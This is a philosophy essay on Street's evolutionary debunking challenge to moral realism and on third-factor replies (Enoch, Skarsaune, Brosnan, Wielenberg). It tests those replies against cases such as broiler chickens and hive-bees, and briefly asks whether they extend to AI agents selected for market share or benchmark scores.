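# Do third-factor defences of moral realism extend to AI agents selected for market share, compute or benchmark scores?

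## Moral realism and the evolutionary challenge to it

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or feels about them. A realist thinks that slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone approved of it. Non-cognitivists reject realism because they hold that moral talk expresses attitudes and does not report facts. Error theorists reject it because they hold that moral talk purports to report facts but that there are no such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) draws the same distinctions but defines realism more loosely, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true. This definition does not require moral truths to be independent of human minds. The debate about evolution depends on that independence, and philosophers who take part in it usually include it in their definition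 of realism. In *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, for example, Koon (2024) requires moral truths to be independent of mind and language.

The philosopher Sharon Street, whose argument most of this literature answers or extends, explains this independence with the claim that Hitler was morally depraved (Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*). His depravity depended on his own attitudes, since he would not have been depraved had he valued peace and human rights. But a realist thinks that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever we or he might think about it. A constructivist, by contrast, might say that a person has a reason to do something if she would judge so after reflecting as fully as possible. On that view she can be wrong about her reasons today, but Street still counts the view as anti-realist, because different attitudes would make different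 things true.

Realists also disagree about what sort of thing a moral fact is. Naturalists identify moral facts with facts of the kind that science studies, much as water is H2O, so they can allow moral facts to cause things. Some say that Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did. Non-naturalists think that moral facts are a distinct kind of fact. A prominent version is David Enoch's "robust realism", which Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, describe as the position that there are objective, absolute and irreducibly normative truths, which our moral judgements represent. A truth is normative if it concerns what one ought to do or has reason to do, and irreducibly so if no description in terms of pleasure, desire or social custom states the same fact.

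Robust realists hold that moral facts cause nothing. This follows partly from how they define natural facts. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, defines a natural fact as one that can explain our observations, and so can be studied empirically. If a moral fact had effects, scientists could study them, and the fact would be natural, which robust realists deny. When a man beats a dog, the yelping, a bystander's anger and the bystander's belief that the beating is wrong all have ordinary causes in blows, nerves and upbringing. On the robust view, the pain makes the beating wrong, but the wrongness has no effects of its own. The usual comparison is with numbers, since the fact that seven is prime causes nothing either. In a passage Lutz quotes, Enoch calls basic normative truths "causally inert".

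Realists who are not sceptics think that many of our moral beliefs are true, so they need to explain why those beliefs match the facts. Neither of the two obvious explanations is available, because our beliefs do not make the facts, or realism would be false, and the facts do not cause our beliefs. Hartry Field raised the same worry about mathematics. He compared the mathematician who believes in abstract numbers to somebody whose beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are nearly all correct, though nothing connects that person with the village.

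### Selection and fitness

Evolution sharpens the puzzle because it offers an explanation of our moral beliefs in which moral facts seem to play no part. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of the conditions for selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), Godfrey-Smith points out that the last condition is slightly too strong. If tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height is inherited, the next generation will be taller even if height has by then stopped affecting survival or reproduction. Selection needs variation in some trait, inheritance of that trait, and rates of copying that differ with it.

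Fitness is how many copies or descendants something leaves compared with its rivals. The word implies no praise, since a virus that spreads well is fit. Speed counts as well as number. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, two types of organism reproduce by splitting in two, type A every day and type B every second day. Each individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring, but after ten days a single A has 1,024 descendants and a single B has 32.

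Lewontin's conditions for natural selection can be met without genes or even living things. He stressed that they name no mechanism of inheritance, and that a population would evolve just as well if children resembled their parents through culture. He also described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a strand of RNA together with a copying enzyme and raw materials. Copying errors produced variants, and those that were copied faster took over the mixture. One variant doubled every 2.0 minutes in the presence of a chemical that slowed the original strand's doubling time to 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical both doubled every minute, so the variant had an advantage only when the chemical was present. Godfrey-Smith considers the difference between natural selection and a breeder's choices to be of no theoretical importance within biology. A breeder's preferences are one more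 reason why some variants leave more copies than others.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street begins from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to seek it out, or kinship as a reason to attack, would soon have no descendants. Across cultures, people think that survival counts in favour of an action, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Street observes that hardly anyone accepts the opposite judgements, such as that we should harm those who treat us well or put strangers before our children. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some of the same pulls, towards helping their young and those who have groomed or fed them.

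Street thinks we inherited older, wordless tendencies, like the tug a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, rather than beliefs such as "one ought to repay favours". Our considered judgements developed on top of these tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own and then mate with the mothers, our considered morality would presumably be different. Street says her argument is conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she describes. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, doubt that the evolutionary hypotheses are credible.

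Grant the premise, and the realist owes an account of how these selective pressures relate to the independent moral facts.

Suppose the selection pressures that shaped our values bear no relation to the moral truths. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might occasionally land there, but nobody should count on it. Since a creature could conceivably hold a vast range of moral views, it would be a fluke, and an extremely convenient one for realists, if our moral beliefs were mostly true. Without that fluke, most of them are probably mistaken.

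A realist may reply that reflection can correct the moral judgements evolution gave us. People argue, reconsider, and give up moral views that came naturally to their grandparents. Street agrees that reflection has changed our moral views a great deal, but denies that it can correct for evolution's influence, because we can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements and what we know about the non-moral facts. If most of the judgements we started with are off track, we are testing mistaken judgements against other mistaken ones.

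If there is a relation, a realist would naturally say that our ancestors did better because they could see what was good and what they had reason to do. Derek Parfit suggested that we may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed and giraffes for long necks. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis to be tested against others. Her rival hypothesis is that moral judgements work rather like reflexes. They connect a circumstance with a response, and selection kept the connections that led to more offspring.

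Most parents think that they ought to look after their children. On the tracking account, they think so because it is true, and ancestors who grasped this truth reproduced more. On Street's account, ancestors who thought so did look after their children, and so left more descendants. Her explanation does not need the moral fact. In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, a defence of realism, Skarsaune concedes that believing in a duty to one's children is useful, but that holding this belief only if and because it is true brings no additional benefit. By contrast, it helps to believe that there is a fire in front of you when there is one, and a creature that believed it at random would do badly. Because the fire can burn you, it has to be part of the explanation. A non-natural moral fact cannot physically harm anyone, and Street asks realists what advantage there could have been in detecting one.

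The tracking account also poorly explains moral tendencies that we now reject. People readily think that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of their own group. Street can explain this in the same way as parental love, since favouring one's group directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken can hardly say that we acquired it by perceiving a moral truth.

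Sharon Street argues that moral naturalism does not escape the evolutionary challenge. Naturalists still have to work out which natural facts are the moral ones, and they can do so only by relying on existing moral judgements, which the challenge has put in doubt. She also rejects the idea that moral insight might be a by-product of some more general ability, as our talent for astrophysics is. In her view, a capacity specialised enough to detect independent moral truths would be about as unlikely to arise by accident as an eye. Realists have replied that she dismisses the by-product explanation too quickly. Evolution shaped the general powers of thought that let us do abstract physics and mathematics, far beyond anything that mattered to survival, and few people distrust mathematics on that account.

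Street responds by giving up realism. If what is valuable ultimately depends on our attitudes, then whatever shaped those attitudes also helped determine what is valuable, so the two can match without luck. We have to give up realism only if tracking is the only relation between selection and moral truth that a realist can offer. Street claims that it is, but Skarsaune thinks this is the weak step in her argument.

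### Removing the reason to believe

Street's dilemma belongs to a family of evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that the evolutionary origin of our moral beliefs removes our reason to trust them, not that it shows them to be false. The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the difference with an imaginary pill that makes whoever takes it believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Napoleon did lose, and discovering that somebody had slipped you the pill would be no evidence that he didn't. But if the pill were the only source of your belief, you would no longer have any grounds for it, and it would belong, in Joyce's phrase, "on the dubious list".

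Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt the story to a pill that produces the belief that baobab trees are native to Australia, which is true of one species. Learning about the pill gives the believer an undercutting defeater, which is evidence that undermines the support for a belief but leaves open whether it is true. Dale and Saad divide debunking arguments into a causal claim, that natural selection significantly shaped our values, and an epistemic claim, that natural selection does not track moral truth. Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs lack justification. Street finds such scepticism far-fetched and treats it as a reason to reject the realism that leads to it.

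Someone in the pill stories who doubts their belief about Waterloo can check a history book. Moral beliefs are harder to check, because anything we might use to confirm one seems to include another moral belief with the same sort of origin. Koon compares our moral sense, as debunkers see it, to a scientific instrument that we have good reason to think unreliable and cannot check against a second instrument.

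Still, explaining a belief without mentioning its truth is not enough to debunk it. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, gives the example of the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Tomorrow's sunrise cannot cause that belief, since causes do not run backwards, yet the belief is as well justified as any. It is justified because the earth's steady rotation causes both the past sunrises that taught us to expect another and tomorrow's sunrise.

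The best-known realist answer to Street is the third-factor reply. It holds that what selection favoured in us, such as survival or the welfare of our children, is itself good, which explains why beliefs formed under selection should often be true even though no moral fact ever caused one. The reply depends on what selection happened to favour in our ancestors. Developers and customers now keep and copy AI agents, systems that pursue tasks with some independence, because the agents win market share, acquire computing power or score well on tests. Is there any reason to expect that what succeeds by those standards is also good, and that the values of such agents would be roughly right?

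## How third-factor replies work: survival, pleasure, cooperation and rights

Street argues that a realist who connects selection with moral truth has to adopt the tracking account. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, thinks this step relies on two meanings of "tracking". In the weaker sense, evolution has tended to bring our moral judgements into line with the truth. In the stronger sense, it did so because making true judgements helped our ancestors reproduce. Street's scientific objections count only against the stronger claim. A realist can give up that claim and still think that our judgements match the truth, provided that something else explains the match.

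The belief that the sun will rise tomorrow matches the truth in this way, since the earth's rotation causes both the belief and the sunrise. A third-factor reply, as Berker describes it, changes one of these two links. The third factor still causes the belief, but it grounds the moral fact instead of causing it. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first, as the beating is wrong in virtue of the dog's pain. Grounding gives moral facts no effects, so robust realists can accept it.

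Let S stand for whatever selection favoured. The general form of the reply is then:

1. Selection favours S: creatures that pursue or promote S leave more descendants than their rivals.
2. S is good. This is the bridge claim, the moral premise that links what selection favours with what is good.
3. Creatures that value S are more likely to pursue it, so selection produces creatures whose beliefs favour S.
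4. Since S is good, beliefs that favour S tend to be true, although no moral fact caused anyone to hold them.

Biologists can investigate steps 1 and 3, but step 2 is a moral claim that biology cannot establish. Street therefore objects that realists who use it assume what she has put in doubt.

Berker points out that S need only be part of what causes the belief and part of what grounds the moral fact. S need only tend to play each role, because nobody thinks our moral judgement is perfect. The thing that selection favours can also differ from the thing that is good, so long as the two are causally connected. For example, selection might have favoured a taste for ripe fruit when what is good is the nourishment the fruit provides. Berker thinks that anyone who denies that moral facts have causal powers, but believes that evolution left us with roughly correct moral views, will almost inevitably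 end up with a third-factor account. Robert Nozick had one in 1981, twenty-five years before Street's paper. He observed that ethical behaviour raises fitness by helping people and not harming them, and that on most theories this is also what makes it ethical.

In *A Defence of the Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, Ip (2020) examines how the factor chosen in each of several third-factor replies relates to evolution, moral belief and moral truth, and finds none of the replies acceptable. These relations vary a good deal because philosophers have proposed very different things for S.

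### Survival

Enoch (2010), in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism*, defends his robust realism with an evolutionary version of what he calls a pre-established harmony explanation. The phrase comes from Leibniz, who thought that mind and body never act on each other and agree only because God arranged them to. In Enoch's explanation, natural selection takes the place of God.

Enoch first argues that the match between moral belief and truth is only rough, so a rough explanation of it will do. No realist supposes that people always get moral questions right, and sound moral judgement takes training. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions, which sets out Enoch's article step by step, reports the further point that a faulty way of reasoning can improve over time as people remove inconsistencies and draw analogies. Selection therefore has to supply only a tolerable starting point.

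Enoch's bridge claim is that survival and reproduction are at least somewhat good. Scarfone (2018), in *The Trouble About Moral Facts*, calls this *pro tanto* goodness, meaning that survival is good but other things may outweigh it. Enoch allows that survival may be good only because it goes with more basic goods, such as freedom from pain, or because it makes other goods possible. The explanation would still hold if some creature were so evil that the world would be better without it, as long as survival is good for creatures like us.

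A woman believes she has a reason to keep away from a cliff edge. Ancestors who tended to think so were less likely to fall, and they left more descendants. If her survival is good, she does have this reason. The fact that keeping away from cliff edges keeps people alive then explains both why the belief spread and why it is true.

For this to work, selection must favour survival, or things that reliably lead to it. Enoch metaphorically calls survival the "aim" of evolution. Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, a critical essay on Enoch's later book, explains this aim as the purpose we attribute to living things when we describe them as if they had been designed.

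The reply bears on a wide range of beliefs, because so many of our values helped our ancestors survive and raise children. But the goodness of survival does not make all of these beliefs true. A father who thinks that he ought to feed his daughter is right if her survival is good. If he also thinks that she matters more than other people's children, the bridge claim does not support that belief, since the survival of other children is good too. A defender of Enoch could add a second moral premise about what parents owe their own children. Otherwise, we need reflection to confirm or reject the belief.

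Enoch's account also leaves one coincidence unexplained. If moral facts have no effects, evolution cannot have its aim because that aim is good, so the aim just happens to be good. Lenman, who finds the whole story "starkly incredible", calls this a miracle and notes that Enoch concedes it. Enoch answers that he has replaced many coincidences, between our different moral beliefs and the different moral truths, with a single one. He also suspects that luck of this kind lies behind other abilities that evolution gave us, such as mathematics, and he doubts that evolution could have aimed at anything else. That doubt is reasonable about natural selection, but a breeder can select for almost anything.

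### Pleasure

Skarsaune uses the same pattern with a different bridge claim, P, which says that pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad. He means that pleasure is good for the person who enjoys it and pain is bad for the person who suffers it. For example, the fact that a swim would give you pleasure is a reason for you to swim. P allows exceptions, provided they are rare.

Pleasure matters in this account because it tends to motivate people to do what they enjoy. Ancestors who took pleasure in nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and standing in their group pursued these things more vigorously than others, and so left more offspring, who inherited the same tastes. Skarsaune speculates that evolution used pleasure, rather than a bare desire to do whatever promotes survival, because pleasure presumably already motivated much older animals and because a disposition to enjoy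 something is an efficient way to store information about fitness in the genes. These likes and dislikes then strongly influenced our considered beliefs about what is worth having.

If P is true, the things that evolution made us value in this way tend to be good, because they are pleasant. Skarsaune denies that this is tracking, since these things had no prior value for our ancestors to detect. When selection made ripe fruit taste pleasant to them, it both gave them a liking for fruit and made eating it good for them. For a realist, the goodness of pleasure is an independent moral fact, and selection only determined which things would be pleasant.

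This makes the match much less fragile than Enoch's. If our ancestors had evolved to relish carrion, as vultures apparently do, eating it would have been pleasant for us and so, on Skarsaune's view, good for us. The same would be true of anything else selection had led us to enjoy. Skarsaune's account needs only creatures that feel pleasure and pain and come to value things through those feelings, whereas Enoch's needs selection to favour one particular good, survival.

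Street foresaw a reply of this sort and thought realists were not entitled to it. She argues that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it unreflectively takes the sensation to count in favour of stopping it. If realists deny this, they must admit that we might naturally have enjoyed pain and sought it out, which is hard to believe. If they accept it, they admit that the badness of pain depends on our attitudes, which realists deny. Skarsaune replies that Street fails to distinguish four states of mind: disliking a sensation, wanting to be rid of it, believing that one has a reason to be rid of it, and believing that it is bad. Pain cannot require either belief, because animals without concepts can suffer. It may well require dislike, but realists such as Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel never claimed that what is good for people is independent of their likes and dislikes.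 They hold that pain is bad for whoever feels it and that no opinion could make it fine, though which events are painful depends on the creature.

Skarsaune claims that the realist is safe whether P is true or false. If P is true, selection has pushed our beliefs towards the truth in the way just described. But if pleasure is not usually good for the person who feels it, we are mostly wrong to think that opera lovers have more reason to go to the opera than people who are bored by it, or that a happy day at the beach is better than a dull one at the office. If pain is not usually bad, the fact that a hammer blow would hurt is no reason to avoid it. And if your headache is not bad for you, Skarsaune finds it hard to see why it should be bad in any wider sense, or why anyone should have a reason to offer you an aspirin. So many of our beliefs involve pleasure and pain that a large number of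 them are false if P is false.

Street objected that realism leads to a far-fetched scepticism. Skarsaune replies that it does so only if P is false. In that case evolution would have led us badly astray, so the scepticism would be correct and no objection to realism.

Both halves of the argument depend on how closely our beliefs about value are tied to pleasure and pain. Skarsaune admits that selection probably influenced us in other ways too. Street's own examples include returning good for good and ill for ill, admiring altruists, and favouring one's own group over outsiders, none of which seems to be mainly about enjoyment. Skarsaune thinks these tendencies are weaker, because people can and do reject them. Christian ethics forbids returning ill for ill, Nietzsche scorned the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the bias against outsiders. By contrast, he thinks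 we cannot talk ourselves out of believing it is bad to starve or to have our legs broken. He concludes that, if P is true, selection did most to shape our views about food, health, happiness, sex and social standing, and pushed those views towards the truth. It may have misled us elsewhere, but less strongly. He does not claim to have settled how strong these other influences were.

The beliefs in which Skarsaune has most confidence are mainly about a person's own good, and P implies little about duties to others. If P is true and a mother delights in her child's happiness, that happiness is good for her, and she has a reason to promote it. It does not follow that she owes the child anything, or that she would still have a reason to care for the child if her delight faded. If a man enjoys humiliating a stranger, P implies that his pleasure is probably good for him, unless sadism is one of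 the rare exceptions, but it does not imply that he is acting wrongly.

Skarsaune explicitly distinguishes P from agent-neutral claims, such as the claim that anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. He argues that if P were false, a pain that is not bad for the sufferer could hardly give other people a reason to act. He does not argue the converse, that if a pain is bad for the sufferer, everyone else has a reason to relieve it, and P alone does not imply this. A creature could be right about everything that is good for itself and have no true beliefs about how to treat others. A realist who hopes to defend ordinary morality as well as prudence will therefore need a further premise.

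### Cooperation

Kevin Brosnan's third-factor reply, in *Do the Evolutionary Origins of Our Moral Beliefs Undermine Moral Knowledge?* (2011), starts from the belief that cooperation is morally good. People who hold this belief are more likely to help others than people who don't. Their help promotes fitness, which may explain why the belief spread, and it also promotes well-being, which may be part of the reason why cooperation is good. The bridge claim is that what promotes rather than hinders well-being is good.

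Debunkers observe that selection would have given us this belief whether or not it was true, and infer that our holding it has no connection with its truth. Brosnan grants the observation for the sake of argument but rejects the inference. By analogy, once you know all about today's weather, a barometer reading doesn't help you predict tomorrow's storm any better. But falling barometers and storms still go together, because today's weather affects both.

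He makes the point precise with probabilities. Write Pr(X | Y) for the probability of X given Y. Let B be the claim that we believe cooperation to be good, G the claim that it is good, and H the claim that holding this belief helps our group. Brosnan needs two assumptions:

- Pr(B | H) > Pr(B | not H): we are more likely to hold the belief if holding it helps our group.
- Pr(G | H) > Pr(G | not H): cooperation is more likely to be good if believing in it helps our group.

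Suppose also, as debunkers would insist, that once we know whether the belief helps the group, its truth makes no further difference to how likely we are to hold it. Then Pr(B | G) > Pr(B | not G), so we are more likely to hold the belief if it is true than if it is false.

Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose there is a 50% chance that believing cooperation is good helps the group (H). We have an 80% chance of holding the belief if it helps and a 20% chance if it does not. Cooperation has a 70% chance of being good if the belief helps and a 40% chance if it does not. If cooperation is good, the probability that the belief helps rises to about 64%, so the probability that we hold it is about 58%. If cooperation is not good, the probability that the belief helps falls to about 33%, and the probability that we hold it is 40%. The belief's truth played no part in causing it,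 but the fact that we hold it is still some evidence that it is true. Brosnan compares a belief that we would be equally likely to hold whether or not it was true to a stuck weather vane.

The assumption about Pr(G | H) depends on a moral premise, because helping a group makes cooperation more likely to be good only if the well-being of people in the group matters. Brosnan accepts that purely factual premises never support a moral conclusion, not even by making it more probable. For example, the fact that mosquito nets are cheap and would prevent millions of deaths makes it more likely that we ought to distribute them only if preventing deaths is worth doing. But Street and Joyce assume for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, and Brosnan thinks that "whatever promotes well-being is good" is as reasonable a candidate as any.

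On this account, a capacity to form true moral beliefs can be a by-product of selection, like the whiteness of our bones. The explanation also works for non-natural moral facts. If cooperation had made people worse off, it would not have been good and might well not have spread.

This reply requires a process that favours cooperation because of helpful behaviour that also makes people better off. The beliefs it supports are about helping others, so it comes closer to ordinary morality than Skarsaune's P does. But helping one's own group can harm people outside it. Members of a raiding party cooperate, and their group may flourish while the villages they raid do not. If everyone's well-being counts, the bridge claim does not support this sort of cooperation, although selection might favour it.

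Brosnan agrees that the tracking is imperfect, since plenty of behaviour promotes fitness without well-being, or well-being without fitness. Unlike Street, he relies on reflection to correct some of the errors. Suppose one person thinks that we should help relatives but not neighbours, another thinks that we should help neighbours but not foreigners, and both are wrong because we ought to help people regardless of distance. Either of them could still ask why anyone deserves help at all, and might answer that people suffer without it. That reason applies to foreigners as well. So false beliefs can lead to true ones when they already contain some truth. Brosnan concedes that this would not work for wildly false beliefs, and that nobody could reason from "always torture others" to its opposite. He concludes only that natural selection could track moral facts, though not perfectly, and does not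 argue that we have moral knowledge.

### Rights

Erik Wielenberg, who defends robust realism without appealing to God, uses mental faculties such as the ability to reason as his third factor, rather than something creatures pursue, such as survival, pleasure or cooperation. *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, a Moral Apologetics essay by a critic who thinks that morality needs God, sets out his reply. Certain faculties evolved because they raised the fitness of creatures that had them. Wielenberg argues that it is widely agreed that, if rights exist at all, any creature with these faculties must have rights. A creature also needs these faculties to believe that rights exist, because it could not form the thought without them.

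It follows that no creature can be mistaken in believing that it has rights, because anyone able to hold the belief has the faculties, and anyone with the faculties has rights. The sentence "I can write" is similar, since writing it down makes it true. The faculties explain both the belief and the rights, so neither has to cause the other.

Wielenberg therefore assumes less than Enoch does about the direction of selection. His argument doesn't require that survival be good, or that belief in rights ever helped anyone to survive. The faculties might have spread because they helped our ancestors to hunt or to plan for the winter. The argument does require that there be rights and that the faculties be enough to confer them. The critic in *Moral Apologetics* grants that the model is consistent but doubts that the faculties are enough. The critic asks why having reason should give a creature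 special moral standing if reason evolved as a tool for survival, as the thumb did. A rhesus monkey's skill in the treetops is useful to the monkey, and nobody thinks that it confers rights.

Unlike Skarsaune's P, the premise bears on how we should treat others, because rights place obligations on other people. The argument guarantees that anyone who believes they have rights does have them, but someone with rights may still fail to believe it, because the faculties are necessary for the belief and may not be enough to produce it. People can also be wrong about the rights of others. A slave owner has all the faculties that Wielenberg has in mind, and uses them to conclude, correctly, that he has rights and, wrongly, that his slaves do not, and the slaves' rights have no effect on his belief. The argument also doesn't specify which rights people have, or whether infants and animals, who may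 lack the faculties, have any.

The replies therefore make different demands, and a selection process that met one of them could easily fail another.

| Version | Bridge claim | What it demands of the selection process |
|---|---|---|
| Enoch | Survival and reproduction are at least somewhat good for creatures like us. | It must favour survival, or things that reliably lead to it. |
| Skarsaune | Pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the one who feels it. | It must work on creatures that feel pleasure and pain, and shape their values by changing what they enjoy and what hurts them. |
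| Brosnan | What promotes rather than hinders well-being is good. | It must favour cooperation of a kind that also makes people better off. |
| Wielenberg | Certain mental faculties are enough to give a creature rights. | It must produce creatures with those faculties, for whatever reason. |

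## How far fitness and value coincide in living things

All these third-factor replies except Wielenberg's depend on selection favouring good things. The fitness–value coincidence holds if what a selection process favours is mostly good. To test it in a real species, we can compare pairs of variants of a trait in one population, such as hens that sit on their eggs and hens that abandon them. The coincidence holds for that population if, in most such pairs, the variant that leaves more descendants is also the better one.

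Skarsaune's reply concerns only what is good for the creature, which can be bad for others. A cuckoo chick, for example, benefits from pushing its foster parents' eggs out of the nest, but this kills their young. A realist who wants to vindicate ordinary morality needs traits that are good overall, counting everyone they affect.

Enoch uses the coincidence of fitness and value in traits and lives to explain a further match between moral beliefs and moral truths. In a passage from his later book that Lutz quotes, he says that the normative judgements we accept are very often true and those we reject are very often false. If selection favoured bad traits as often as good ones, creatures that came to value whatever it favoured would often be wrong.

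In the universal version of the claim, fitness and value coincide in anything that undergoes selection, living or not. A realist could instead defend a narrower version. The sentient version covers only species whose members can have experiences that feel good or bad. The social version covers only social species that raise dependent young, as humans do. It is enough for a realist who wants to defend only human moral beliefs, but it implies nothing about the products of any other kind of selection.

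### Things that feel nothing

The universal version is hard to believe. When one strand of RNA took over Spiegelman's test tubes because it was copied faster, nothing in the tubes was better off. The smallpox virus was very fit for centuries and killed about three in ten of the people it infected. Hardly anyone thinks the vaccination campaign that wiped it out destroyed something of value.

Someone could reply that it is good for a thing to exist and leave successors, even if the harm it does outweighs that good. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a similar view in 1877. According to Lillehammer's *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, Sidgwick attributed it to Frederick Pollock, a follower of Darwin, who held that the ultimate good was "being with the promise of future being". Sidgwick thought this view conflicted irreconcilably with common sense. He favoured happiness as the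 criterion of good, and by that criterion a virus has no good of its own.

Darwin, who did not hold Pollock's view either, took the general good of the community as his standard of morality. He defined the general good as the greatest possible number of individuals in full health and vigour, with all their faculties perfect. This standard depends on both the number of individuals and their condition, and selection can raise one while lowering the other.

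### Broiler chickens

The sentient version is more plausible. Animals feel pain when something injures them and pleasure when they eat or rest, and those that felt the reverse would have died young. A healthy, well-fed animal therefore tends to feel better than a sick, hungry one, and it also tends to leave more offspring. But selection removes a source of pain only if it leaves the animal with fewer descendants.

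Broilers are chickens raised for meat. Since the 1950s, breeders have chosen the parents of each generation largely for how fast their offspring grow and how little feed they need. A commercial broiler now weighs more than four times as much as a 1950s bird did at the same age. Farmers usually slaughter it at about six weeks, months before it could breed. They kill more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them broilers. Many broilers walk badly by slaughter age because their muscles have outgrown their skeletons, and some die before then because their hearts cannot supply such large bodies.

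Broilers leave no descendants, so the fitness belongs to the breeding lines that produce them. The fast-growing lines have almost entirely replaced the slow ones in large-scale farming. The parent birds inherit the same appetite and would become too heavy to breed well if they ate freely, so farmers ration their feed and keep them hungry for much of their lives. The broiler is one of the most successful birds ever by number of copies, but its vigour, which is also part of Darwin's standard, is poor.

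In the wild, a fowl with weak legs is easy prey and leaves few chicks. A broiler with weak legs only has to reach the feeder until its sixth week, so its pain has very little effect on whether its line continues to be bred. Breeders have since begun to select for sound legs and hearts as well, partly because lame and dead birds cost them money. Suffering affects which birds are bred to the extent that it affects something the breeder measures.

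A defender of the sentient version could restrict it to natural selection. Godfrey-Smith would give this restriction little weight, since he sees no important theoretical difference between a breeder's choices and other causes of unequal reproduction. Natural selection also produces awkward cases. A female cod can lay several million eggs in a season, and if the population is steady, only about two of her offspring on average live to breed. The rest starve or are eaten, most of them very early. If very young fish can suffer, which is uncertain, then a cod's way of being fit produces a vast number of short, bad lives.

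The chickens do not refute Skarsaune, however, because a creature can value what is good for it while its life goes badly. If a broiler could form beliefs about its own good, it would presumably think that food is good and that the ache in its legs is bad, and it would be right about both. The chickens are a bigger problem for Enoch's reply, which depends on survival and reproduction themselves being good.

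### Hive-bees

The social version has an obvious rationale. Parents who feed and protect helpless young leave more descendants, and animals that live together and interact repeatedly often do better if they cooperate. Most people think care and cooperation are good, so in species like ours selection might plausibly have favoured much of what is right.

But honeybees are social, and they raise helpless young. Workers feed the larvae, clean the cells and defend the nest. In autumn they also drive out the drones, many of whom are their brothers, and the drones die of cold or hunger. By then few queens are left to mate with, and the drones would eat honey that the colony needs for the winter. A queen will also try to kill rival queens, often her daughters or sisters.

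In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin imagined people living under the same conditions as hive-bees. He wrote that unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. Frances Cobbe, a contemporary critic, thought this account of morality destroyed it. She argued that if our conscience comes from such a source, it is only the provincial prejudice of one small world, and better-informed people on Mars would smile at it.

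Lillehammer uses the exchange to separate two worries about moral beliefs. The first is that we would hold them even if they were false. The second is that if we had evolved differently, we would have had very different moral beliefs, although the moral facts would have been the same. Darwin's example raises this second worry, which Lillehammer calls the contingency challenge.

Darwin answered Cobbe that the instincts of bees had developed for the good of their community. A realist can use this to argue that one basic duty may require different acts in different circumstances. Parents ought to dress their children warmly in a cold country but not in a hot one, and both duties follow from the duty to look after children. Perhaps the bee-people's duty to kill their brothers and our duty not to kill ours both follow from a duty to promote the good of the community. The bee-people would then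 be right about their duties, and fitness and value would coincide for them too.

Sidgwick was more hopeful, and suggested that "a superior bee" would look for a milder way of limiting the population. Darwin replied that human beings had often not done so, and cited societies that practised female infanticide. Lillehammer observes that this reply undermines Darwin's answer to Cobbe. Darwin's standard commits him to approving of killing baby girls if that was also for the good of those communities, and he does not show that it wasn't. Joyce takes Cobbe's side, and asks whether Darwin means that the bee-people's killing of their brothers would be irrational.

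So sociality and dependent young are not enough, and it also seems to matter whose reproduction depends on whom. A worker bee rarely has offspring of her own, and her genes reach the next generation mainly through the queen's. In autumn, a brother with no prospect of mating uses the colony's food without helping it reproduce. Among humans, most adults can have children, and a brother can hunt, look after his nephews and return a favour. We could narrow the social version again, to cover only species in which most individuals can breed and are worth having as partners. This excludes the bees, but it makes the match between fitness and value depend on quite specific facts about how our ancestors lived.

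### Counting the human cases

Even this narrow version has exceptions. Selection plausibly favoured loyalty to one's own group and, with it, worse treatment of outsiders, but most people reject, at least on reflection, the idea that outsiders deserve worse treatment. Infanticide may be another exception. During a famine, a mother who abandoned a newborn to save an older child might have left more descendants than one who tried to feed both and lost them. Many people would call her choice tragic rather than wicked, so it is hard to say whether some of these cases are exceptions.

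Fitness and value need to coincide only for the most part, so a few exceptions are harmless. But it is hard to tell how many exceptions there are, because we decide which of the tendencies favoured by selection are good using moral judgements that selection helped to shape. We should expect most of those tendencies to count as good by our standards. The bee-people could make the same assessment and conclude that killing one's brothers is good. If evolution has shaped our evaluative attitudes as much as Street thinks, it has also shaped the result of our assessment. We do reject some of our evolved tendencies, which shows that the result is not entirely fixed in advance, but not how far we should trust our remaining judgements.

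An independent standard would help. Sidgwick thought he had found such a standard in three principles he considered self-evident: that one ought to aim at one's own good, that from the point of view of the universe any one individual's good matters no more than any other's, and that general rules should apply impartially. Peter Singer has defended the same approach, arguing that reason lets us follow objective standards whether or not doing so spreads our genes. On this view, the bee-people would have failed to grasp some moral truths, as a species might fail to grasp some mathematical truths, and their failure would be no reason to doubt people who had grasped them.

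The principle that everyone's good matters equally is an especially useful test here because selection is unlikely to have favoured it directly. A parent who cared no more for her own child than for a stranger's would probably have left few descendants. Judged by this principle, caring for children and cooperating tend to do well because they make people better off, but caring less about outsiders fails. Fitness and value would then coincide, but only partly.

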